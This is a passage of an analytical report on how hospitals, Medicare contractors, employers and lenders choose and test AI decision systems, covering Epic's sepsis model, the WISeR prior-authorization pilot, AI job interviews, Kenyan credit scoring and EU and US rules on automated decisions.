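A cheaper method uses differences between loan officers. If applications reach officers at random, a strict officer and a lenient one will see similar applicants. Suppose the strict one accepts 50 out of 100 and has two defaults, while the lenient one accepts 60 and has five. The ten extra borrowers account for three more defaults, a rate of 30 percent, which a researcher can compare with the default rate just above a scorecard's cutoff. With real data this takes thousands of applications, and it can't measure the default rate among people whom every officer would refuse.

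Comparisons of scoring with human judgment are becoming harder to make, because few lenders still have staff who decide on ordinary consumer loans without seeing a score. Newer tests mostly compare one model with another. Prosperity Now's *From Scores to Signals*, for example, analyses 44.7 million mortgages and finds that two scoring models both rank borrowers reliably but classify their risk differently.

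## What organisations select for when they buy AI decision systems

A lender that accepts a bad borrower eventually sees the loss in its own books. Other buyers of AI decision systems often get weaker feedback. A hospital may not notice that its software failed to flag a patient, and an insurer that refuses to pay for a treatment usually saves money whether or not the patient needed it. An inaccurate system can therefore stay in use for a long time unless the buyer tests it.

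### Hospitals and their records vendors

In 2024, 71 percent of American hospitals had at least one predictive model that worked with their electronic records, up from 66 percent in 2023, according to the federal office for health technology (ASTP, 2025). Hospitals use such models, for example, to estimate which patients are likely to get worse.

A hospital's choice of model often follows from its choice of records system. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports that 80 percent of hospitals with predictive models used some from the company that supplied their records software. About half used models from other companies, and half used some they had built themselves. Of the hospitals with the leading vendor's records system, 90 percent used predictive models, against 50 percent of the rest. This may be because that vendor's customers are larger and richer, since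 ASTP found that small, rural and independent hospitals were slower to adopt. But the vendor's model is also the easiest to start using, because it runs inside the software that already holds the patient data.

Many hospitals rely on the vendor's word that a model works. In a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, 61 percent of those with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, and fewer than half had tested them for bias, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. The 2024 figures were higher, at 82 percent for accuracy and 74 percent for bias, and 79 percent of hospitals monitored models after launch. The rise may be real, though the two surveys may not have counted the same things. ASTP also found that fewer hospitals did these checks for all or most of their models, so a hospital that had tested one model in ten could still be among the 82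 percent.

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger system. Hospitals that depended most on a vendor were therefore among the least likely to check its claims.

The failure of Epic's sepsis model is a well-known example of what a local test can find. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic, the largest American records vendor, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that regularly scored each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who develops the condition higher than a random patient who does not, so a coin toss would get 0.5 and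 a perfect model 1.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They found an AUC of 0.63. Scaled down to 1,000 stays, their results at the alert level they studied look like this:

| | Model gave an alert | No alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient had sepsis | 22 | 44 |
| Patient did not have sepsis | 159 | 775 |

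The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and about seven out of eight alerts were false. It was even less useful than that, because doctors had already recognised many of the cases it caught. Only about five of the 22 patients had not received antibiotics in time.

The Michigan hospital had switched the model off in April 2020, when the pandemic changed its mix of patients and caused many false alerts. Staff noticed the false alerts because each one interrupted somebody's work, but it took a study to count the missed cases. Epic objected that hospitals had to choose an alert level that suited them, but in 2022 it overhauled the model. The health news site STAT reported that Epic now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it, and had adopted a more standard definition of sepsis.

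Even a careful hospital has trouble measuring how well such a model works once staff act on it. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the records will show a false alarm.

Hospitals presumably buy early-warning models to treat patients in time, but convenience seems to better explain which model they end up with. Cost may be growing more important, since the share of hospitals using predictive AI for billing rose by 25 percentage points in a year and the share using it for scheduling rose by 16. A hospital can quickly see whether a billing tool brings in money. The surveys did not establish why hospitals bought particular models, and a hospital that takes whatever its vendor offers may have hoped for accuracy, low cost or both.

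### Medicare's contractors and how they earn their fees

Health insurers often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get approval before the insurer will cover a treatment. Traditional Medicare, the American government's insurance for older people, almost never required it before January 2026, when it began a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there must now ask private companies to approve 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain. The companies may use AI to assess the requests, but a clinician must review every refusal.

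The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, chose six companies. It described them as having demonstrated success in managing prior authorization for other health plans, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). But a private insurer might call a reviewer successful for saving money. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that CMS also noted that private Medicare plans already used AI to streamline their reviews. This resembles Alchian's account of firms that copy what successful firms have in common.

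One contractor, Humata, advertises speed. It says it gives an "immediate yes" in 88 percent of cases where the clinical data supports approval (Tahir 2026, *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). If the data supports approval for 70 out of 100 requests, about 62 get it at once. The figure doesn't show what happens to the other eight, how many of the 30 unsupported requests also get a yes, or who decided which requests the data supported.

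CMS pays the companies a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a request. According to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS starts with average Medicare spending on the treatment in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for quality. If this comes to $100 for one kind of injection, the company earns $100 for refusing a request for it and nothing for approving one.

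In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, 82 percent of people do not appeal a refusal, although more than 75 percent of appeals succeed, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026). If a WISeR contractor wrongly refused 100 injections and patients responded in the same way, 18 would appeal and about 14 would win. The contractor would keep $8,600 for the other 86 wrong refusals. Poor quality scores reduce a contractor's pay by only 5 to 10 percent, according to CMS records described in Cohen's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (2026), so it would still have at least $7,740.

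WISeR has safeguards that should make wrong refusals less profitable than this. Doctors may resubmit a request as often as they like, and the contractor pays for each new review. It can earn only one payment per patient for a given service, and it gets nothing if it later has to reverse the refusal. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold pay or remove a contractor from the pilot. How well these safeguards work depends on how often doctors persist and how many decisions the auditors check.

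The rule that a clinician must review every refusal works only if clinicians spend enough time on each review. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a private insurer, had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each after software had flagged it. Cigna disputed the account.

Equifax in the 1970s rewarded branches for adverse information, and WISeR rewards refusals more directly. But the appeals court held in 1982 that evidence of a bad incentive is not evidence of bad decisions. Two WISeR contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. A high refusal rate could be correct, because CMS picked services that it thought doctors overused. Somebody would have to review a sample of the patients' records to find out.

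CMS's early complaints were mostly about missed deadlines and missing letters, which are easier to check than whether a refusal was wrong, because that takes medical training and the patient's file. Between January and March it wrote to four of the six companies. It told Genzeon that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some after 23 days, when the limit was three. Zyter had sent no decision letters, and Innovaccer's online portal had missed two opening dates. As Hanson describes the letters, only the one to Virtix questioned a pattern of refusals, and it also complained about blank and incomplete letters.

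The launch suggests that accuracy was not the priority. About a month beforehand, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. CMS would not move the date, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request until the software was ready, writing that "auto-affirming is the only path available." EFF, the digital rights group that sued for these records, had also asked for any accuracy or bias tests of the companies' systems. It says important questions about the AI remain unanswered.

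The pilot reduced use of the treatments it covered. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country over the two years before the launch and the six months after it. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that use of steroid injections for back pain fell 15 percent relative to other states, and use of the other covered services fell about 20 percent. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, which makes it likely that prior authorization caused the drop. The effect on injections shrank from about 21 percent in the first quarter to 9 percent in the second.

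Injections fell 7 percent in the pilot states and rose 14 percent elsewhere, according to the raw figures in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). Much of the effect on injections was therefore to prevent growth. The study could not show whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. It also compared WISeR with almost no prior authorization, so it cannot show whether AI did better or worse than ordinary human reviewers would have. Some doctors may have stopped requesting treatments just to avoid the paperwork.

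Patients bear most of the harm from delays and wrong refusals. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Cantwell's office, reports that 16 hospitals in Washington state were waiting four to eight weeks just for approval of procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. Cantwell opposes the pilot, but the records released by CMS also contain complaints about patients in pain who had waited weeks for an answer. According to Federal Budget IQ, CMS has said it will monitor hospitalisations, deaths and other outcomes, which would be a better measure of accuracy than the number of refusals.

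A desire to cut spending explains WISeR's design better than a desire for accuracy or legibility. CMS wants to spend less on treatment, whereas a finance company that bought scorecards mainly wanted to spend less on deciding. CMS could reply that its purpose is to stop useless treatment and that savings measure its success. Paying contractors a share of the savings fits both explanations. But a buyer that cared only about accuracy could pay equally for correct approvals and correct refusals, and CMS did not choose that. Congress may end the experiment before its effects on patients are known. A House committee has voted to cut off its funding, and the spending law that keeps it running expires on 11 December 2026.

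### Screening tools and the interview experiment

Employers have some reason to care about accuracy, since hiring the wrong person may lose them months of wages. But they rarely learn about the good applicants they turned away, and "a good employee" is harder to define than a repaid loan. Sellers of screening tools have been able to do business without publishing much proof that their products work. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan et al., 2020) examined the public claims of 18 sellers and found few details of how they had validated their products. Many of the tools learned from the performance of a customer's current employees, so they also had the problem of selective labels.

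Some of these tools responded to things that have nothing to do with the job. In 2021 journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested software that judged applicants' personalities from video, and found that putting a bookshelf in the background changed the scores.

Companies have dropped tools that performed badly. Amazon spent several years building software to rate job applicants from their CVs, trained on ten years of applications. Reuters reported in 2018 that the software marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and often recommended unqualified people almost at random. Amazon closed the project. HireVue, which sells video interviews, stopped analysing applicants' faces, saying that this added little to what it could learn from their words. A privacy group had already complained to the Federal Trade Commission about the practice, so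 poor performance may not have been the only reason.

There is much better evidence for using AI to interview job applicants. Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* reports an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that had built its own AI interviewer. The experiment covered 70,884 applications for 48 entry-level customer service postings in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer, or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters then made the decision, using the interview and a standardised test. The AI therefore replaced the equivalent of the investigator in the Equifax example, who gathered information, but not the underwriter, who used it to decide.

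The recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. In fact applicants interviewed by AI received 12 percent more job offers. They were also 18 percent more likely to start work and 17 percent more likely to be in the job after 30 days, as the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) reports. These last two figures count all applicants, including those who got no offer, so they need some unpacking. Suppose that 100 people from the human-interviewed group start work and 80 of them are still there a month later:

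| Interviewer | Started work | Still there after 30 days | Share who stayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| AI | 118 | 94 | 79% |

The AI interviews led to more hires, who were about as likely to stay as people hired after human interviews. Of the 18 extra hires, 14 stayed. Extra hires would probably have done worse if the employer had simply lowered its standards, so the human interviews had apparently led recruiters to reject people who would have been just as suitable. *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?* adds that the company was no more likely to dismiss people hired after an AI interview.

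This is a stronger test than lenders had when they bought the first scorecards. Random assignment made the groups comparable, and Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI*, set out their main questions in advance, which makes it harder to report only the flattering results. But thirty days is a short time, and staying in a job doesn't show that someone does it well. The result may also not apply to jobs where an interviewer needs to judge more than whether someone can talk to customers.

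It is less clear that the AI saved labour. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7 percent of the AI interviews, and that recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews as those conducted by people. If a review took ten minutes instead of five, the firm would still save time by not conducting the interview, though less than it might have expected.

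PSG had a commercial interest in finding more people to hire from the same pool of applicants, and more accurate interviews helped it do that. The firm measured both the accuracy and the commercial benefit. Brian Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* that PSG now uses randomised tests to deploy its own AI. Employers in general are more likely to have bought screening tools to save recruiters' time than to improve accuracy, because they bought many of them with little evidence that the tools picked better people. A score for every applicant also gives a manager something to show if anyone questions a decision, and no public evidence separates that motive from the wish to save time.

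### Machine learning and the older scores

Lenders have the most practice at testing predictions, and they have often gained little from newer methods. Unlike a scorecard, a machine-learning model can detect when one fact changes the importance of another, for instance that a short time in a job matters mainly for people who already have several debts. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster et al., 2022) found that such a model predicted default on American mortgages somewhat better than a standard statistical model did, but that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white borrowers to gain from the change. Blattner and Nelson's work on thin credit files suggests something similar.

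Lenders also have reasons to prefer simple models. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) reports that Fair Isaac has said it uses simpler models because they are easier to explain and perform about as well. The paper also quotes a data scientist at a large Kenyan bank, who described the bank's usual method as "just simple". According to the scientist, the bank sorts each fact into ranges and fits a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a yes or no. That is close to how Fair Isaac built scorecards in 1958.

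Language models can read documents that a scorecard cannot, such as a letter explaining a gap in employment, but evidence about their lending decisions is harder to interpret. Donald Bowen and colleagues (2024) gave several models American mortgage applications, varying the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended approval less often for black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, and an instruction to avoid bias removed most of the gap. Newer models may behave differently. The experiment also did not compare the recommendations with repayment, so it does not show whether a language model would choose better borrowers than a credit score does.

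### Building a credit score in Nairobi

Kenya is a good place to study how lenders build credit scores from little information. About a third of adults there borrow from mobile-money providers, and many have no useful credit bureau file. From February to November 2025, Mwesigwa observed four start-ups developing credit scores in Nairobi. He also interviewed 30 people from start-ups, banks, phone companies, regulators and other organisations. The study uses pseudonyms for the companies and their products.

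The best records belong to Safaricom, the phone company behind the payment service M-Pesa, and it does not share them freely. The start-ups instead asked borrowers for permission to read their text messages, which include one from M-Pesa after every payment. People then had to interpret the messages. A senior employee of one start-up, Moonshot, spent four hours reading transactions to see how people earned and spent money. Another team labelled 50,000 messages for an American lender and added categories it knew would matter locally, such as sports betting. The women who coded Fair Isaac's paper files at home in the 1960s did much the same job.

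A new lender has no repayment records to analyse, so it begins with weights that experienced staff make up. One consultant called this "guesswork, but expert guesswork". Moonshot's first model was based on how much money had passed through a person's account in the past six months. The company expected people with large sums to repay a loan of 500 shillings, about $4, but only about 20 percent of borrowers did. Moonshot concluded that people with plenty of money did not care about the small penalties and often owed money to several lenders, whom they repaid when they felt like it.

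Moonshot gave up that model and studied borrowers through surveys and focus groups. It also stopped giving everyone a yes or no. Somebody who looked riskier might get a smaller loan at first and a larger one after repaying it. Because the loans were tiny and fell due quickly, the company found out that its model was bad early and with small losses. Hospitals and mortgage lenders usually cannot detect a bad model that way.

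Moonshot later marketed its scoring more confidently. At a launch party in Nairobi, it said its new score was 80 percent better than three industry-standard scores at telling good borrowers from bad ones, but it did not name those three. A bank in the audience could not have checked the claim without trying the new score on its own customers.

Banks and start-ups usually compare scores by the Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUC minus one. It runs from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. The data scientist at the large bank considered 0.3 decent for new applicants and 0.6 good for existing customers. (By that measure Epic's sepsis model got 0.26 in Michigan, although predicting illness and predicting default are very different tasks.)

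A scorecard's Gini measures only how well it ranks applicants by risk, so a bank can use a scorecard with a high Gini and still see many loans go bad. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 applicants would default and the bank lends to 800. Even a perfect score, which ranks all 700 good applicants first, leaves the bank with 100 bad ones, a default rate of 12.5 percent. One bank product manager complained that he had bought or used scorecards with a Gini of 0.8 or more and still seen 15 to 30 percent of loans go bad. Mwesigwa and colleagues argue that so high a Gini should have produced defaults of 3 to 6 percent, and that the true Gini must have been much lower. The scorecards may well have been worse than advertised, but the bank's cutoff and the mix of applicants could explain some of the high default rate.

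The same manager explained why lenders put up with so many defaults. In the mass market, he said, 20 to 30 percent of new borrowers do not repay, but those who do tend to go on repaying. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans of $10 for a fee of $1, and 20 people default. If the other 80 keep borrowing and always repay, it comes out ahead by the third loan:

| Loan | Borrowers | Defaults | Profit or loss | Running total |
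| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 100 | 20 | −$120 | −$120 |
| Second | 80 | 0 | +$80 | −$40 |
| Third | 80 | 0 | +$80 | +$40 |

The first loan works as a test, much like the trial loans that Durand proposed in 1941. A better score that cut first-round defaults from 20 to 10 would still have made the lender $170 by the third loan instead of $40. But a lender can survive with a fairly weak score as long as it keeps the customers who repay. The manager said that large companies like Safaricom could lend to their established customers without any scorecard.

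The Kenyan government had a different aim for the Hustler Fund, which it launched in 2022 to lend to people whom other lenders excluded. An engineer at a phone company told Mwesigwa that the fund's designers set aside betting and account turnover, which lenders normally used, because using them would have ruled out too many people. The president also announced that defaulters would not go on a credit bureau's list. The engineer put repayment at well below 40 percent, compared with around 60 percent for mobile loans generally, and said the companies involved saw the fund as "a political promise, not as a business decision". A civil rights group reported a default rate of 68.3 percent and called on the government to scrap the fund. In 2025, the official responsible for the fund defended it by pointing to the five million borrowers, out of 26 million, who were repaying well.

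The fund's score may have ranked borrowers badly, but the high default rate does not prove that, because the government wanted to reach risky borrowers and removed one of the penalties for not repaying. The fund's stated purpose was to provide access to credit, and it did reach a great many people, but it is much harder to defend as a business.

Accuracy explains more of the private lenders' buying decisions than of those in the other three fields, because the lenders lose their own money when a score is wrong and find out within weeks. They also wanted to grow, and a score that lets a lender accept more applicants can be worth buying even if it ranks them no better than the old one. Mwesigwa and colleagues watched people build and sell scores but did not compare lenders that bought a score with lenders that did not, so we cannot tell from their study how much each motive mattered.

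These lenders also have little reason to look for mistakes that hurt honest borrowers, because a lender that turns one away loses only the fee on a small loan. Moonshot treats many loan applications from one phone under different numbers as a warning sign, which may well catch fraud. But poor and rural families in Kenya often share a phone. Phone companies also resell numbers that have gone unused for a while, so a new owner can be linked to a stranger's bad debts.

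## Rules for automated decisions since 2023

The law can give buyers a reason to look for mistakes that cost them little, such as wrongful refusals. Lawmakers can require evidence that a system predicts well, records of how a company built and uses it, a reason for each refusal, or a person with the power to overrule the system. Only the first requirement directly addresses accuracy.

### When a score counts as a decision

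The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect people. Credit bureaus could argue that they only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. SCHUFA, a German bureau, made this argument to a woman who was refused a loan after it sent a lender negative information about her. It disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

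The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, rejected the bureau's argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that a bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender "draws strongly". According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused applicants whose scores were too low. The judges also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have owed the woman no explanation, and the bank could not have given one because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

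EU law now prohibits this kind of scoring unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. An authorising law must require suitable statistical methods and steps to reduce errors and discrimination, and must let people ask for human intervention. German law already required the data to be "demonstrably relevant" to the prediction under a scientifically recognised method. This requirement resembles the 1970s American standard for a sound scorecard and, like that standard, sets no minimum for how well a score must predict. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether the German law adequately authorised the scoring.

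A lender cannot avoid these rules by having a clerk sign whatever the score implies. If 1,000 applicants score too low and staff accept five of them, the score plainly determines the outcome. If staff accept 200, the lender could argue that people are making the decisions, though the CJEU set no threshold. A German lender therefore has a legal reason to let staff depart from the score. American lenders have had a legal reason to prevent such overrides, which bank examiners treated as a warning sign in 1997. Judging by Freddie Mac's test of human underwriters, more overrides might well make lending less accurate, although a person can still catch errors in the file.

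### What an explanation must contain

In Austria, a phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet found her uncreditworthy. When she asked why, the bureau said it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated that her credit was very good.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a woman scored by a credit bureau was entitled to an explanation, in clear language, of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The ruling required less than an expert appointed by a Vienna court had thought she needed. The expert wanted the bureau to give her the data about her, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different answers earned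 the same value. The expert also wanted it to list the scores it had produced under the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check its account.

It might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data. The barber's bank, for example, could tell him that a clean credit bureau file would have put him above the cutoff. If a company claims part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria's law had generally denied access in such cases, but the CJEU ruled that a blanket exclusion was not allowed.

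This kind of explanation is easy to give with a scorecard. In a machine-learning model, the effect of the bad mark may depend on the barber's other answers, and several different changes might each have got him the loan, so the company has to choose which ones to mention. Even an honest explanation doesn't show whether the score works, because a company could accurately explain a score that predicted repayment no better than a coin toss.

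### The Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, through national laws. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000. Lenders must check that a borrower is likely to be able to repay, using relevant and accurate information such as income and expenses. They may not take that information from social networks, and they must document their procedures.

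Under the Directive, if a lender's assessment involves automated processing, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and have a person review the decision. These rights apply more broadly than the GDPR's rule, which covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means. A lender whose staff really weigh the score against other evidence may fall outside the GDPR's rule but still owe the borrower a review. As in the American law on credit reports, accuracy means that the facts about the borrower are right. The Directive does not require a lender to show that its model predicts repayment.

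The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, comes closer to requiring that. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and similar uses. Lenders have not yet had to comply.

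The accuracy duty requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and maintain it while the system is in use. The instructions must state that level and how the provider measured it. The Act sets no minimum, so a company selling a credit score with a Gini coefficient of 0.3 could comply by declaring 0.3, as long as that was appropriate for the score's intended purpose. The declaration would still help buyers, because a bank can check the stated Gini against the result on its own customers, much as the Michigan researchers checked Epic's figures. Moonshot's comparison with unnamed rivals gave buyers no such figure to test.

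The provider must also build and test the system with data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and must check the data for gaps and possible biases. These requirements could make lenders confront the problem of selective labels, but a company might satisfy them by describing its method of reject inference.

Before selling a system, the provider must write a technical file on its purpose, design, data and tests, and keep the file for ten years. The provider must also design the system to record events automatically while it runs, and to let staff understand its limits and override it. A lender must assess the risks to people's fundamental rights before first using the system. For credit scoring, the provider checks its own compliance, and no outside body has to examine the file before the sale.

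Systems already in use when the duties begin will generally be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A lender may therefore put off replacing an old model with a more accurate one, to avoid the new paperwork.

### The end of the federal effects test

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over the equal credit rules, known as Regulation B, from the Federal Reserve in 2011. In guidance issued in 2022 and 2023, it said lenders had to give their specific, actual reasons for refusing credit, even if they used a complex model or the reasons were missing from the Bureau's sample form. If a model had cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too general. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself requires lenders to give reasons, and the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, an official summary of the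 2026 changes, still lists notices of refusal among the subjects of Regulation B.

Federal agencies have stopped using the effects test, under which a neutral practice could count as discrimination. An executive order in April 2025 told them to abandon it as far as possible. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the Bureau had dropped the test from inspections and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission followed in August, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

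The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule in force since 21 July 2026, amends the regulation to state that the Act does not recognise the effects test. It also deletes an official comment that neutral factors in credit scoring systems could be challenged under the test.

The legal argument is about the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The Supreme Court has allowed claims based on a practice's effects under employment and housing laws whose wording mentions those effects. The Bureau found no such language in the Act and thought the Federal Reserve had relied too much on committee reports when it recognised the effects test in 1977. Opponents replied that one of those reports expressly allowed courts to look at effects. They added that courts must consider whether a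 violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which suggests that a violation can be unintentional. One federal appeals court has directly held that the Act allows claims based on effects, but the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

The Bureau also worried that lenders would avoid "innovative or cost-reducing" policies if they could not predict the effects on protected groups, or would take race into account to protect themselves. Many opponents thought the test was especially important for AI models, because a model can have a discriminatory effect that nobody intended. The Bureau had little evidence about the size of either effect. The GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, notes that the Bureau expected compliance costs to fall but lacked the data to estimate by how much. The Bureau also accepted that some consumers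 might find it harder to get credit.

Suppose a card company has two models that predict default equally well. One accepts 40 percent of black applicants and the other 50 percent, while both accept 70 percent of white applicants. Under the effects test, a refused applicant could argue that the company should have used the second model. Under the new rule, the company may use the first, even if it knows about the second, provided it did not choose the model because of race. Mortgage lenders still face the test under the Fair Housing Act, so the change matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). Credit scoring also spread first in small loans and cards.

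Two groups of plaintiffs have sued to restore the test. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others filed the first case in Washington in May. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development group filed the second case in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

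States can still apply their own tests. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* cites New Jersey's 2025 rules and a Massachusetts settlement with Earnest, a student lender. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million after the state's attorney general alleged, among other things, that it had not tested its AI models for unfair effects on black and Hispanic applicants. The Mortgage Bankers Association is suing New Jersey, arguing that the state's rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

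Colorado's legislature passed a broader AI Act in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect. As passed, it required companies that used AI for important decisions, including lending and hiring, to take reasonable care against discrimination. A company that had the required risk programme, assessments and notices would be presumed to have taken that care. This would reward companies for completing paperwork, although the state could still try to prove that a company had been careless.

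### Paperwork and the size of the firm

The main European and American federal rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Evidence of accuracy | Records | Explanation | Human review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | Suitable statistical methods | Enough to show compliance | Yes | On request |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Accurate facts about the borrower | Documented procedures | Yes | On request |
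| AI Act, from December 2027 | A declared level, with no set minimum | Technical file and automatic logs | Yes | Staff able to override |
| Regulation B | Validation, if a scorecard gives points for age | Kept for 25 months | Reasons for refusal | Not required |

All four rules require explanations and records, but none sets a minimum level of accuracy or requires a company to show that its system predicts better than the method it replaced. This repeats the pattern of the 1970s, and the end of the effects test strengthens that pattern in the United States. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA* (2026) concludes that lenders' legal risk now depends less on statistical outcomes and more on how they make and document decisions. The advice a lawyer gave bankers in 1976, that subjective methods invited lawsuits, still largely applies.

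American law in the 1970s made a loan officer's judgment harder to defend than a score, but European law now gives lenders some reason to prefer the loan officer. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions and the AI Act place extra duties on automated systems, so a loan officer who decides without software has less to document and explain. Few lenders could handle their applications that way, so the law is more likely to affect which model they choose, giving them a reason to prefer a simple one. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers plain logistic regression, and a lender that believes it does not may keep its old scorecard for that reason.

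Compliance also costs large lenders less per application. If a technical file and related tests cost €200,000, a lender with 20,000 applications pays €10 for each, while one with two million pays 10 cents. A small lender can buy a score from a provider that has already written the file, which may help large vendors as the bureau score once helped Fair Isaac. The AI Act allows small companies to use a simpler form and limits their fines. Nobody can yet measure whether this is enough, because the duties have not taken effect.

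The American change should in principle help small lenders, and a credit union association told the Bureau that its members would welcome the flexibility. But another commenter expected banks to keep their fair-lending programmes largely unchanged, because states and private plaintiffs could still sue. Compliance has also become a business for firms such as BLDS and SolasAI, two of the plaintiffs in the Washington case, which help lenders test for discrimination. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that the rule would affect such firms. Their financial interest is a reason to want independent evidence that this testing helps applicants, though it does not make their legal argument wrong.

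### Whether audits and explanations change outcomes

Regulators can reply that records and reasons help people find errors that would otherwise stay hidden. The CJEU reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision unless they understand why the company made it. The Austrian customer's case supports this, since her request for an explanation exposed the contradiction between the good score she was sent and the assessment that lost her the contract. The process can also be slow. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but the bureau gave her no further information, and in February 2025 the courts were still working out what it had to disclose.

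The evidence on people's access to their own records is better. In a 2012 study for Congress, the Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 consumers check their credit reports. About a quarter found a possible error that might have affected their credit, and about one in twenty moved to a better risk class after the bureaus made corrections. Letting people see their files can therefore change what they pay to borrow. But these consumers had help, and they were checking facts; a person cannot tell from one file whether a score gives the right weight to a missed payment.

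Audits can find faults that no individual could see. In 2018 researchers published error rates for face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. All three products were much worse at identifying the sex of darker-skinned women than of lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test a year later, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, had error rates of 31 and 23 percent for that group. The comparison is imperfect because nobody knows how much Amazon's and Kairos's software had improved over the same period, but publicity probably sped up the repairs. The auditors had also chosen the test themselves and named the companies.

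Audits that companies arrange for themselves may achieve less. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the law left employers to judge whether their tools were covered, so outsiders could not tell which employers were exempt and which were breaking the law.

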